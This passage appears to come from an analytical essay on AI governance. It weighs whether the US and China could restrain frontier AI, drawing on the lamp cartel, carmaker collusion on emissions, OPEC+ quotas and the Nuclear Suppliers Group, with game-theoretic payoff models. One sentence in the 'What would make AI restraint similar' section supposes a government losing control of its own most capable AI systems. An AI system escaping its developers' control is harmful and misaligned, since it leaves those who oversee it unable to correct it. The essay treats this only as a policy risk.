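General Electric's main patent on tungsten filaments protected the American market until it expired. Imports of large tungsten bulbs then rose from under 1 million in 1929 to nearly 12 million in 1930, and most imports after 1930 came from Japan. The Japanese bulbs sold for about 10 cents in the early 1930s and later for as little as 5, while General Electric and its licensees charged 20 cents for bulbs of 60 watts or less. Bright attributes the surge to the end of the patent, low wages and the yen's fall of over 40 percent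 against the dollar between 1931 and 1932.

These bulbs did not end the restraint on technology. They were less efficient than American ones, varied more in quality and burned out sooner, so Bright considers them a bad bargain in almost every case. General Electric responded in 1932 with a 10-cent bulb. The 60-watt version lasted only 500 hours. The company also sued importers over its remaining patents, and in 1933 the US Treasury imposed anti-dumping duties. Imports of large bulbs leveled off at about 25 million a year, then fell to 10 million by the end of the decade.

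American firms without a licence made slower but steadier progress. Their share of the US market for large bulbs grew from 2 percent in 1929 to 14 percent in 1941. They took market share from imports and the smaller licensed makers, while the shares of General Electric and Westinghouse barely changed.

The Scandinavian challenge came from customers. Cooperatives in Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland objected to the cartel's prices and organized their own producer, Luma, in 1931. Luma forced the cartel to charge less and made about 30 percent of Sweden's bulbs during the 1930s. By 1938 a 60-watt bulb cost 33 cents in Sweden, compared with 48 cents in Germany and 70 in the Netherlands, though Bright warns that exchange rates distort these comparisons.

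Entry and the end of patents therefore weakened the cartel somewhat after 1930, but members still controlled 80 to 90 percent of Europe's production until the Second World War. They had extended their agreements, originally due to expire in 1934, to 1955. The war ended the cartel because members in enemy countries could no longer coordinate. Even without the war, the cartel might not have lasted until 1955, since Levenstein and Suslow find that entry becomes more dangerous with time.

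Britain's national association outlived Phoebus, but its members' share fell from about 80 percent of output in the late 1930s to about 60 percent of supply in 1951. The decline is probably smaller than it looks, because members jointly owned several supposedly separate companies that sold cheaper bulbs through chain stores. The Monopolies Commission wanted an assurance that members would not use these companies as "fighting companies" against independent makers.

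An outsider to the AI agreement might be a much greater threat than the Japanese workshops were. The workshops made a cheap, inferior version of an old product. Similar copies of older AI models would not breach a limit on frontier AI, but an outsider that built a model beyond the limit would defeat the agreement's purpose even if few people bought it.

### American smog and European diesel

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade group, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. According to The Pop History Dig, a history website, the department alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to delay devices that reduce pollution from cars. The companies had shared their pollution-control patents under a cross-licensing agreement since 1955. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reports that the government also accused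 them of using the agreement to hold down what they paid outside inventors. The government claimed that the carmakers installed some devices only because companies outside the industry had developed similar ones.

The car makers denied this, and Chrysler argued that the charges would discourage joint work on pollution. The parties settled after eight months of negotiation, according to the court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* (1969). The companies paid no fine and admitted nothing. The settlement, a consent decree, barred them from sharing confidential information about emissions technology or conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association* (1982).

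Because the case never went to trial, no court decided whether the agreement had delayed anything. A later private lawsuit, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), didn't settle the question either, because the plaintiffs conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay or any conspiracy to stop other firms from making the devices.

The European case is better documented. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue, which drivers have to refill. A larger tank lets the car clean more of its exhaust or go further between refills, but it takes up space. In its letter on *Case AT.40178* (2021), the European Commission's competition department says that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen coordinated the size of these tanks and the distance between refills from June 2009 to October 2014. They also told each other how much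 AdBlue they expected their cars to use. Competition Intelligence's *Commission fines car manufacturers* (2021), a blog post on the decision, says the companies in effect signalled to each other that none would aim to do better than the law required.

The European Commission fined Volkswagen close to €500 million and BMW close to €375 million, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). It reduced the fines by 20 percent because the case was novel, as Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) explains. No earlier EU cartel decision had rested only on a restriction of technical development.

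Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by revealing the cartel to the Commission, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*. Regulators offer this immunity to put cartel members in a prisoner's dilemma over whether to confess. No account of the case mentions a member that instead broke the agreement by building a bigger tank. The coordination had ended three years before the Commission's inspectors arrived in October 2017, so the cartel's exposure can't explain why the companies stopped.

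The Commission did not object to much of the companies' other cooperation. They could standardize the opening through which drivers add AdBlue, for example, and could set minimum quality requirements for parts because each remained free to demand more. The understanding about tanks, by contrast, discouraged companies from doing better. An AI agreement could contain both kinds of rule, but shared minimum safety standards would be much easier to keep than a ceiling on capability.

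### Why the car makers had little reason to cheat

A company that fits a better pollution control pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to people who breathe the air. The American devices added as much as $50 to the price of a car in the late 1960s. If buyers won't pay extra, a firm that makes its cars cleaner than its rivals' loses money, so T is below C.

A member might still want an agreement. If one company sells a much cleaner car, regulators learn that such a car is possible and may require every company to make one. A rival without the technology would then be worse off than if it had developed its own. It would want to hold back only if it expected the others to do so. We can compare this coordination game with a prisoner's dilemma and with a situation in which restraint pays whatever the rival does. For car makers, "racing" means doing more than the law requires:

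| | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game | Restraint always pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative payoffs (C, T, R, S) | 3, 5, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 0, 1 |
| Best choice if the rival complies | Race | Comply | Comply |
| Best choice if the rival races | Race | Race | Comply |
| What an agreement must provide | Monitoring and punishment | Confidence that the rival will comply | Nothing |

In a coordination game, patience matters less than confidence. Suppose that a member thinks its rival will comply with probability p. Complying is worth at least as much as racing when

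pC + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)R

which rearranges to

p ≥ (R − S) / [(R − S) + (C − T)]

With the payoffs in the table, the member complies if it thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that its rival will. Meetings and shared data can give it this confidence without fines, since nobody gains by lying about an intention to hold back. The European Commission similarly said that the companies had "removed the uncertainty" about whether any of them would go beyond the legal requirements, according to DieselNet, a website on diesel technology.

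The American companies' agreement to share patents would have reduced T further. Each company had less reason to invent a better device because it would have had to share it with the others. Pooling patents may have had the same effect on the lamp makers, although they still needed fines.

There is some evidence against this explanation. The absence of a testing laboratory doesn't prove that the car makers trusted each other, because anyone can measure the tank in a car on sale. Drivers also dislike refilling, so a company might have won customers with a larger tank. The Commission thought the coordination could limit competition over this feature. It is also unclear why the companies kept discussing the subject for five years if none of them was tempted to cheat. Most likely, they had little reason to cheat by offering cleaner exhaust but a modest reason to cheat by offering less frequent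 refills.

### What would make AI restraint similar

An AI agreement would resemble the car makers' if neither country gained by advancing alone, but at present each seems likely to gain. The car makers agreed to avoid spending on emission controls that would have benefited the public, and each would have been inclined to avoid it anyway. A country that limits frontier AI gives up commercial and military advantages to reduce a danger to everyone, so it would prefer that its rival do so instead.

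This could change if the danger fell mainly on the country that advanced. A government that expected to lose control of its own most capable systems would have no reason to build them first, whatever its rival thought. Whether governments that fear AI would still cheat depends on how they weigh this danger against the advantage of building first. Each government would also have to believe that the other's fear was real. It would not be enough for scientists to be worried, or even for both leaders to say they were.

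Sharing could also reduce the gain from going first, because neither country would gain a lead if each had to give the other any advance it made. But the car makers could see each other's devices as soon as they went on sale, while a government could keep an advance secret and share only the results it didn't need. Sharing would also give both countries the capability they had agreed to avoid.

Even if AI restraint became a coordination game, the United States and China might need inspections. The payoff S, for a country that holds back while its rival advances, could be far worse than anything a car maker faced. If S fell from 0 to −8 in the table's coordination game, each government would need to be 90 percent sure that the other would comply before it complied itself. Meetings might have been enough to reassure BMW about an agreement on tank sizes, but they are unlikely to make military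 rivals that confident in each other.

The American car makers also had more control over outsiders than the United States and China would have. Companies such as W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry developed exhaust controls, but the car makers rejected them and chose their own designs for new cars. An AI developer in a third country would not need American or Chinese approval to use what it had built.

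## Saudi Arabia and Russia: two leading oil producers and the outsiders

Oil exporters can't stop other countries from drilling. If they hold back output to raise the price, they also make it more profitable for everyone else to produce. Even so, since 2016 Saudi Arabia and Russia have led a group of more than 20 states that has tried to restrain output. The two compete for the same customers and neither can command the other, so their partnership is a useful test of whether restraint that depends on two states can survive their quarrels and outside competition.

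### How the producers set and check quotas

The price of oil fell from over $114 a barrel in 2014 to about $27 in 2016. American companies were extracting more oil by fracturing shale, and other producers kept pumping too. On 30 November 2016 the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which Saudi Arabia leads, agreed to cut output by 1.2 million barrels a day. Ten days later Russia and ten other countries agreed to cut another 558,000, according to OPEC's *Declaration of Cooperation* (2018). The combined group became known as OPEC+.

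Saudi Arabia was to cut about 486,000 barrels a day, according to an OPEC official at a press conference transcribed by Oil & Gas 360, and Russia was to cut 300,000. Together they accounted for about 45 percent of the promised cuts. BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reported that OPEC's cut depended on other producers taking part, and that Russia would cut only as long as OPEC's members kept their word. Both sides were using a version of the threat in the repeated game.

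The agreement soon benefited Russia. Oil rose from less than $30 a barrel at the start of 2016 to $54–55 in early December. According to OSW (2016), a Polish research centre, the Russian government estimated that higher prices would bring in about 400 billion extra roubles that year and shrink its budget deficit by around 13 percent.

Each country's quota starts from a baseline, the output level from which the group measures cuts. Libnanews' *OPEC+* (2026) explains that members argue about baselines because, when everyone cuts by the same percentage, a country with a higher baseline is allowed to produce more. Under a 10 percent cut, a country with a baseline of 5 million barrels a day has a quota of 4.5 million. If it persuades the others to raise its baseline to 5.5 million, its quota rises to 4.95 million, almost as much as before the cut.

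Members therefore have a reason to build capacity they have promised not to use. An AI agreement that limited each country to a percentage of its existing computing power would similarly encourage both countries to buy chips before the talks began.

OPEC+ has tried to settle these arguments by hiring a company to assess the capacity of 19 of its then 22 members. That company would not assess Russia, one of the group's two leaders, or Iran and Venezuela, all of which were under Western sanctions. Another company would assess these three, or the group would use their average output over three months, according to CursDeGuvernare's *OPEC+ a decis să întrerupă seria de creșteri de producție* (2025).

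A committee of ministers monitors compliance, using monthly reports from technical staff. Kuwait chaired the committee at first, with Russia as alternate chair, but Saudi Arabia took over at the end of 2017 and Russia became co-chair. Outside firms such as S&P Global Platts also publish estimates of each country's output, so members don't have to rely on what the others report.

The two leaders' control of the committee has caused resentment. Iran's oil minister walked out of the committee's June 2018 meeting and told reporters that Iran might block a Saudi plan to ease the cuts, according to Petroleum Economist's *Opec's risky metamorphosis*.

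### Did the two leaders comply?

The committee reports compliance as the cut that members made divided by the cut they promised. Compliance averaged 107 percent in 2017 and was 129 percent in December, according to Sweetcrude Reports (2018). Azernews' *OPEC reveals new voluntary production adjustments* reported that by late 2018 compliance had averaged 116 percent since the cuts began, although November's figure was slightly below 100.

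These figures combine the two leaders with everyone else, which could hide cheating by either one. In December 2017 the members cut about 510,000 barrels a day more than they had promised. Russia could have produced 300,000 more, cancelling its whole promised cut, and the committee would still have reported 112 percent. A figure above 100 percent doesn't prove restraint either, because some members produce less than their quotas when their fields or pipelines fail.

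Saudi Arabia probably did more than its share. In December 2016 its energy minister said it would cut production substantially, to below the level it had promised, according to IBTimes UK's *Non-Opec members agree to cut oil production to ease oversupply*. By January 2020 it had made the largest reductions in the group. Russia spread its first cut over six months, so it could not have complied in full from the start. It had also failed to deliver promised cuts 15 years earlier, according to DW's *Non-OPEC members agree to cut production to boost prices* (2016). BOFIT's *OPEC and Russia agree on further cuts in oil production* (2019) concluded that the producers had kept to their ceilings "at least to some extent", partly because the two leading producers were working together.

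Members that produce too much are supposed to compensate by producing less later, which serves the same purpose as the lamp cartel's fines.

### How restraint helps outsiders

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, modelled an industry in which some firms form a cartel and choose a price. The firms outside take that price as given and produce as much as they profitably can. The cartel can sell only what is left, its residual demand:

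residual demand = total demand − outsiders' supply

Their numerical example can be rescaled to represent ten identical oil producers. At a price of P dollars, buyers want 100 − P million barrels a day. Each extra barrel costs more to extract than the last, and an outsider maximizes its profit by producing P/10 million barrels a day. If all ten compete, the price is $50, and each produces 5 million barrels and makes a profit of $125 million a day.

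Now suppose that two of them form a group. The eight outsiders supply 0.8P, so residual demand is

(100 − P) − 0.8P = 100 − 1.8P

A $1 price increase cuts the group's sales by 1 million barrels a day because buyers use less oil, and by another 0.8 million because outsiders produce more. The most profitable price for the two members is $50.51. To reach it, they cut their combined output from 10 million barrels a day to 9.09 million, but the outsiders add 0.40 million, replacing 44 percent of the cut.

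Each member earns $1.3 million a day more than under open competition, while each outsider gains $2.5 million a day without restricting its output. If the outsiders had been unable to increase their output, the members could have gained almost three times as much.

The same calculation for groups of other sizes gives:

| Members in the group | Price | Output of each member (million barrels a day) | Output of each outsider | Daily profit of each member | Daily profit of each outsider |
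|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.00 | – | 5.00 | – | $125.0 million |
| 1 | $50.13 | 4.76 | 5.01 | $125.3 million | $125.6 million |
| 2 | $50.51 | 4.55 | 5.05 | $126.3 million | $127.5 million |
| 3 | $51.15 | 4.35 | 5.12 | $127.9 million | $130.8 million |
| 4 | $52.08 | 4.17 | 5.21 | $130.2 million | $135.6 million |
| 10 | $66.67 | 3.33 | – | $166.7 million | – |

Whatever a cartel's size, outsiders do better than members. But each departure lowers the price, so a member does not necessarily gain by leaving. d'Aspremont and colleagues call a cartel internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining.

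A group of three is both internally and externally stable. A member earning $127.9 million would get only $127.5 million if it left, because the price would fall to $50.51. An outsider earning $130.8 million would get $130.2 million if it joined. A group of two is internally stable but not externally stable, since a third producer would gain by joining. Three is the only stable size in this example, however many more producers there are. Ten producers would all do much better if they all joined, but each would then want to leave.

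The result depends on how much one producer's departure moves the price. Real producers differ in size. If a country as large as Saudi Arabia left, it would lower the price it receives as an outsider, while a small producer's departure would barely change the price.

The stability test also assumes that members comply for as long as they belong to the group. *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) points out that the test covers joining and leaving but does not explain how to enforce an agreement among members. In the group of two, a member's last barrel costs about $45 to extract and sells for over $50, so each member would like to produce a little more in secret. An agreement must satisfy the incentive constraint as well as pass the stability test.

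Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) applied the stability test to treaties on pollution and other shared problems, and found that they can achieve little when many countries share the resource. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) presents an example from Barrett's work in which ten identical countries can reduce a pollutant that harms them all. The stable treaty has three members and achieves about 12 percent of the possible gain from full cooperation. The other seven countries get cleaner air while doing no more than they would without a treaty.

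A third country could likewise benefit from a US–China limit on AI without accepting one itself.

### The price war of March 2020

In early 2020 the pandemic was reducing demand for oil, and the existing OPEC+ agreement was due to expire at the end of March. On 5 March OPEC's ministers agreed in Vienna to cut a further 1.5 million barrels a day and called on Russia and its partners to support the plan. The plan would have brought the total cut to 3.6 million barrels a day.

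Russia refused the next day. Its officials wanted to extend the existing cuts for at least three months and see how far demand fell, but OPEC rejected this. The price of oil fell by 10 percent.

American shale made the disagreement harder to settle. Shale companies generally needed more than $40 a barrel to keep going, and most had planned on $55–65 for 2020, so Saudi Arabia and Russia were helping these competitors by supporting the price. The issue had already come up at the 2016 press conference, where a questioner asked whether shale producers would gain from the cuts and the OPEC official replied that the aim was to rebalance the market.

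On 8 March Saudi Arabia offered customers in Europe, Asia and the United States discounts of $6 to $8 a barrel. Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell by about 30 percent, its largest drop since the 1991 Gulf War. Two days later Saudi Arabia announced that it would raise output from 9.7 to 12.3 million barrels a day, slightly more than its state oil company was thought able to pump. Russia planned to add 300,000 barrels a day. The United Arab Emirates promised 4 million, although outside estimates put its capacity at 3.5 million.

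Oil fell below $20 a barrel in late March and lost about two-thirds of its value in the first quarter, according to OPEC's statement to the IMF (2020). Saudi Arabia and Russia both lost revenue. The Russian government had forecast a budget surplus of 930 billion roubles and now expected a deficit, and the Saudi state oil company cut its planned investment from $35–40 billion to $25–30 billion.

On 2 April 2020 President Trump told the Saudi crown prince that the United States might withdraw its military support unless OPEC and its allies cut output. A week later Saudi Arabia and Russia agreed to the largest cut in the history of the oil market. The participants would together cut 9.7 million barrels a day in May and June, 7.7 million for the rest of the year, and 5.8 million from January 2021 to April 2022. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *OPEC agrees massive deal to cut oil output* (2020) reports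 that most countries measured their cuts from their October 2018 output, but Saudi Arabia and Russia both measured theirs from 11 million barrels a day. Because they shared a baseline, the two countries did not have to argue over which deserved a higher one.

Outsiders also cut back. Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC+ updates historic record production cuts* (2020) forecast that the United States, Brazil, Canada and Norway would reduce supply by around 5 million barrels a day. Storage space was still so short on 20 April that sellers of American oil for May delivery paid buyers about $37 a barrel to take it.

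### Punishment, or an attack on shale?

Saudi and Russian officials both denied that they were fighting a price war, so we have to infer their motives from what they did.

Saudi Arabia seems mainly to have been punishing Russia. It offered the discounts two days after Russia refused to cut output, and agreed to cut its own output again once Russia agreed to do the same. It had also just proposed a deeper cut that would have raised the price shale companies received for their oil, so it probably wasn't planning to drive them out of business.

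Saudi Arabia, however, was using the price war to win a negotiation, whereas punishment in the basic model is a response to cheating. Russia had not cheated. It had openly declined new terms while the old ones were still in force, and Saudi Arabia, unlike the railways of the 1880s, knew exactly what its partner had done.

Shale explains Russia's refusal better than it explains the Saudi response. Russia had less reason to cut again if American companies would take the sales it gave up. The United States had also imposed sanctions on Rosneft, Russia's largest oil company, in February, and some news outlets suggested that Russia wanted to retaliate. Russian officials instead said they refused because nobody yet knew how far demand would fall.

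Saudi Arabia may have welcomed the damage to shale, too. According to the consultancy Globalshift, it had led OPEC to stop restraining output in 2014, when shale was growing and prices were falling. In 2020 only 16 shale companies could drill new wells profitably at $35 a barrel. Many companies stopped drilling, and at least one large producer declared bankruptcy. But the US Energy Information Administration forecast that American output would fall only from 13.2 million barrels a day in May to 12.8 million in December because of the price war. The harm is also weak evidence of intent, since low prices hurt every high-cost producer.

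The most likely explanation combines both motives. Outside competition made restraint less valuable to Russia, and Saudi Arabia then tried to make refusing more expensive. In the basic model's terms, shale had lowered C for both leaders, and Russia learned from the price war how bad R could be.

It is harder to say whether the punishment worked. Russia agreed to a much larger cut than the one it had rejected, but demand had collapsed in the meantime. The International Energy Agency estimated that even if producers cut 10 million barrels a day, the world's stockpiles would grow by 15 million barrels a day. Both countries might have had to cut that much even without a price war. American pressure also helped end the price war, and no one could press the United States and China in the same way.

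### Lost customers and departing members

The partnership survived, and Saudi Arabia, Russia and several others made further cuts in 2023. But by early 2024 OPEC's share of the crude oil market had fallen to 27 percent, its lowest in decades, according to Gulf Business' *#Declaration of Cooperation*. Part of this drop came from Angola leaving OPEC rather than from lost customers.

In April 2025 eight leading OPEC+ members began to increase output again, partly to win back market share. By September they had reversed 2.2 million barrels a day of voluntary cuts, a year ahead of schedule, as Fakti.bg's *OPEC+ freezes oil production quotas in December* (2026) reports. They then began to reverse a separate cut of 1.65 million barrels a day. They paused in early 2026 and finished in September of that year. Output rose more slowly than the quotas. Petroleum Economist estimated that between March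 and August 2025 nine OPEC members achieved only 63 percent of their planned increase.

Several members have left OPEC. Qatar announced its departure in 2018, Ecuador left in January 2020, and Angola left after a dispute over its quota. The United Arab Emirates, OPEC's third-largest producer, left both OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026. The UAE had about 14 percent of OPEC's capacity, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, quoted in Drilling Contractor's *UAE announces withdrawal from OPEC* (2026). By August, Venezuela was also considering leaving, according to Oil & Gas 360's *Venezuela weighs OPEC exit as producer group faces growing fragmentation* (2026).

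The Emirates had a strong economic reason to leave OPEC. They produced 3.4 million barrels a day before the United States and Israel began a war against Iran in February 2026, and had spent $150 billion to raise their capacity to 5 million by 2027, according to News Ghana's *UAE Quits OPEC After Nearly Six Decades in Historic Energy Shift* (2026). Selling all 5 million would increase their revenue unless the price fell by more than 32 percent. Wood Mackenzie considers them better able to withstand low prices than other members, which makes them harder to threaten with a price war.

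The war may have made it easier for the Emirates to leave. In the model, a member stays because its departure would lower the price. But fighting had restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, so the Emirates couldn't immediately export much more oil, and the price hardly moved when they announced they were leaving. Politics also mattered. Iran, a fellow member, had attacked the Emirates with missiles and drones for weeks, and their relations with Saudi Arabia had been getting worse for years.

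Saudi Arabia and Russia were still working together in late 2026. Their December quotas were 10.478 million barrels a day for Saudi Arabia and 9.949 million for Russia. On 29 November OPEC+ postponed its decision on 2027 output until June, while some members were still disputing the assessments of their capacity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ delays output decision amid shipping cost concerns* (2026). Iraq was openly asking for a higher quota.

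The calm of late 2026 is not good evidence of restraint. Most Gulf members were pumping well below their targets because of the war, according to The Business Times' *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady ahead of tougher call* (2026). A quota doesn't limit a country that can't produce that much anyway. A better test will come when the Gulf states can export freely again and have to decide who gives up sales.

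### Oil wells and knowledge

Like the Japanese workshops that undercut the lamp cartel, shale companies limited what the members could gain from restraint but did not make it pointless. Saudi Arabia and Russia can also reverse some of the growth in shale output by pumping more oil to lower the price. Shale output then falls within months, because companies drill fewer new wells and existing ones run down. However, Saudi Arabia and Russia lose revenue by doing this, and the shale companies can return when prices recover.

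Knowledge of how to build an AI system does not run down in this way. If a third country trained a frontier model while the United States and China held back, the two could resume their own work and overtake that country, or offer better models at prices it couldn't match. The company that built the model might go bankrupt, but the country could keep the model and the engineers.

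## Nuclear suppliers: great powers as a cartel against the spread of a technology

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were preparing for a possible nuclear war with each other, but they worked together to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. They began drafting the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in the middle of the decade, and states started signing it in 1968. According to Gibbons (2021), states that already had nuclear weapons promised not to help others get them. All other members promised never to seek them and agreed to inspections, but kept the right to use nuclear energy peacefully.

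Nuclear suppliers had more control over entry than oil exporters do. A country that wanted a nuclear bomb usually needed equipment from abroad, so the few countries that made it could try to keep newcomers out by refusing to sell. This is probably the best precedent for the part of a US–China agreement that would keep frontier AI from everyone else.

### Why two rivals would collude

Scholars have explained the NPT in two ways. In the "grand bargain" account, most countries joined willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers to one with many. In the "cartel" account, the superpowers forced the treaty on everyone else. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) argues that neither the bargain nor the coercion would have worked without the other.

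Maddux and Macdonald (2017) explain in *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews, that the argument starts from a few states that want the bomb whatever the consequences. If those states get it, their neighbors lose their reason to go without it. In 2018, for example, the Saudi crown prince said that his country would follow as soon as possible if Iran developed a bomb. The superpowers therefore have to coerce the few states to keep the others willing to go without. But coercion takes a lot of resources, and the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply without it.

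The superpowers also have to act together, partly to share the burden and partly so that neither exploits the other. If the United States forced its allies to give up nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union armed its own allies with them, the United States would face more nuclear-armed enemies, and its allies would resent it more.

We can put this into the terms of the basic model. Suppose each superpower has one ally that wants the bomb. Stopping the ally costs its patron c in damaged relations. If the ally gets the bomb, its patron loses a, because a nuclear ally is harder to control, and the other superpower loses e, because it has another nuclear enemy. The four payoffs are:

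- C = −c, if both superpowers stop their allies
- T = −a, if only the rival stops its ally
- R = −a − e, if neither does
- S = −c − e, if only this superpower does

This is a prisoner's dilemma if c is larger than a but smaller than a + e. The incentive constraint, δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R), becomes

δ ≥ (c − a) / e

With invented values of c = 3, a = 1 and e = 4, the threshold is 0.5. If a rises to 2, the threshold falls to 0.25. If a rises above 3, each superpower stops its own ally whatever the other does.

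Coe and Vaynman's explanation of how collusion began amounts to a rise in *a*. France became a more difficult member of NATO, the American-led alliance, after it got the bomb, and China's relations with the Soviet Union also deteriorated. Both superpowers concluded that nuclear allies were more trouble than they had expected, and became more willing to enforce nonproliferation. They bribed and threatened some of their clients into signing the NPT.

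Coe and Vaynman document how the superpowers cooperated to negotiate and enforce the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and found that the reactions fitted their theory. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had doubted.

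The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers in Maddux and Macdonald's collection, doubts that troublesome allies were the main cause. He argues that the superpowers changed course because the Soviet Union could now strike the United States, which made avoiding war more important to Washington than strengthening its alliances. The Soviet Union worried more about a nuclear West Germany than about China. That fear is part of e in the formula, and a larger e also makes collusion easier.

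The disagreement matters for AI because the United States might not mind if an ally built frontier AI. Washington could even see a leading laboratory in Britain or France as an advantage, in which case the value of a would be negative. If a were −1 in the example, the threshold would be (3 + 1) / 4 = 1, and no amount of patience would sustain the agreement. The two governments would then need some other reason to stop their allies, such as a fear that any frontier AI program could cause a catastrophe.

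### Why suppliers undercut each other

Even if the superpowers agreed, other countries could still sell nuclear technology. Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) attributes the spread of nuclear weapons largely to competition among these suppliers. The most sensitive products are plants that enrich uranium or reprocess used reactor fuel to extract plutonium, because a country needs one or the other to make material for a bomb.

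A buyer with many possible suppliers can demand a lower price, a more capable plant or weaker inspections. Gheorghe calculates that a buyer with access to ten suppliers can choose 210 different groups of four to bid against each other. Even a supplier negotiating alone with a buyer knows the buyer could go elsewhere.

Suppliers may undercut each other even if they would all prefer strict rules. Suppose several compete for a contract worth 10. If they all insist on strict inspections, each has an equal chance of winning. If one secretly relaxes its terms, it is certain to win, but every supplier loses 6 because another country may get the bomb.

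With two suppliers, insisting on strict terms is worth 10 / 2 = 5 and relaxing them is worth 10 − 6 = 4, so a supplier that trusts the other to insist has no reason to undercut it. With four suppliers, insisting is worth 2.5, so each does better by relaxing. If they all relax, each gets 2.5 − 6 = −3.5, less than the 2.5 each would get if they all insisted. If contracts recur, sustaining strict terms requires a discount factor of at least 0.2 with four suppliers and 0.33 with ten.

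The real temptation may have been stronger. Orders for nuclear plants are large and infrequent, like the bulk vaccine contracts that the US government used to discourage collusion. According to Gheorghe, early suppliers such as Britain, Canada and France also worried less about the harm because they expected the superpowers to deal with it.

Suppliers also had strategic reasons to sell. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) explains sensitive nuclear help by suppliers' strategic circumstances rather than commercial rivalry. The superpowers' sales to India had a strategic motive, since each feared that the other wouldn't do enough to prevent an Indian bomb.

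India used both kinds of rivalry. In July 1955 Homi Bhabha, the head of its nuclear program, visited Moscow while the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials later told the Americans how much the Soviet Union could offer. They also told Britain that other Western governments were interested, and Britain supplied the designs for India's first research reactor. Canada sold India a reactor that used heavy water from the United States, and an American company helped design India's reprocessing plant. India used the Canadian reactor and the reprocessing plant to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in May 1974.

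### How the Nuclear Suppliers Group formed

India had refused to sign the NPT, and its nuclear test showed that a country could turn imported civilian technology into a bomb. Suppliers were already negotiating more sales. France hoped to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to Iran, Pakistan and South Korea. Brazil wanted to make and reprocess its own nuclear fuel and was seeking help from five countries, including France and West Germany.

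In 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union began working with other suppliers on common rules. Britain agreed quickly, but France and West Germany opposed joining. French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing feared the rules would damage France's standing as a leading nuclear power and its relations with customers.

The superpowers couldn't go ahead without France and West Germany because, as in the oil market, every supplier that joined would have made it more profitable for those two to stay out. Both eventually joined under pressure from Washington and Moscow.

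The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) adopted its guidelines in January 1976. Members were to refrain from selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that had none. If they sold one anyway, they had to require inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They could still compete to sell reactors under inspection, because a buyer without a reprocessing plant can't extract plutonium from the used fuel.

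The South Korean sale shows why the United States had to persuade the sellers as well as the buyer. South Korea began seeking the means to make a bomb in 1969, when President Nixon was reducing the American military presence abroad. It asked Canada for reactors and France for a reprocessing plant. The United States first suggested a multinational reprocessing center, but South Korean officials hoped to use the proposal to play suppliers off against each other.

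American officials then turned to the suppliers. France agreed to withdraw its offer if it received compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea gave up the French plant. The United States also threatened to stop funding reactors it had already sold to South Korea. By January 1976 the South Korean government was backing down. US intelligence analysts had estimated that it could build a bomb within ten years.

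The Soviet Union had the same problem with Romania, a member of its own bloc. In December 1967 it offered Romania a power reactor on condition that Romania use Soviet fuel and return it after use. Romania looked for better terms in the West. Canada's offer was so generous that the head of its own state nuclear company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" In 1976 Romania agreed to buy five Canadian reactors, which produce more plutonium than the Soviet type.

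NSG members continued to undercut each other to some extent. In 1978 France sold Romania shielded chambers in which technicians can extract plutonium from used fuel. It offered a much lower price and less intrusive inspections than an American company that had been negotiating for the same contract. Romanian scientists used the chambers to extract plutonium in 1985.

### The exemption for India

After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, the United States pressed NSG members to tighten their rules. They agreed to sell nuclear technology only to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspectors, not just the imported ones.

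In September 2008 the members exempted India from this requirement. India had not signed the NPT, had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998, and kept its military facilities closed to inspectors. But the United States wanted India as a strategic partner and had negotiated a civilian nuclear agreement with it. The NSG decides by consensus, so the exemption passed only after the members that had objected gave way. India, whose first test had led to the group's creation, could now buy reactors and fuel from its members without giving up its weapons.

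China has supplied nuclear technology to Pakistan, which hasn't signed the NPT either. Gheorghe considers these sales a violation of one of the group's main rules. The United States and Russia want India to join the group, while China opposes this and favors admitting Pakistan.

A US–China agreement on AI could run into similar disputes. The United States might ask to exempt Britain or Japan, and China could then demand an exemption for a partner of its own. If either refused, the other might make an exception anyway.

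### How many countries did the suppliers stop?

Gheorghe's theory predicts that suppliers will compete most freely when several great powers are intense rivals, and least freely when there is only one great power. To test this, she identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants, using sources in eight languages, including documents from twenty archives. She then compared sales, the number of suppliers and the number of nuclear-armed states across three periods.

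| Period | Great powers | Control of sales that the theory predicts | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two, with intense rivalry | Weak | 7 gained weapons |
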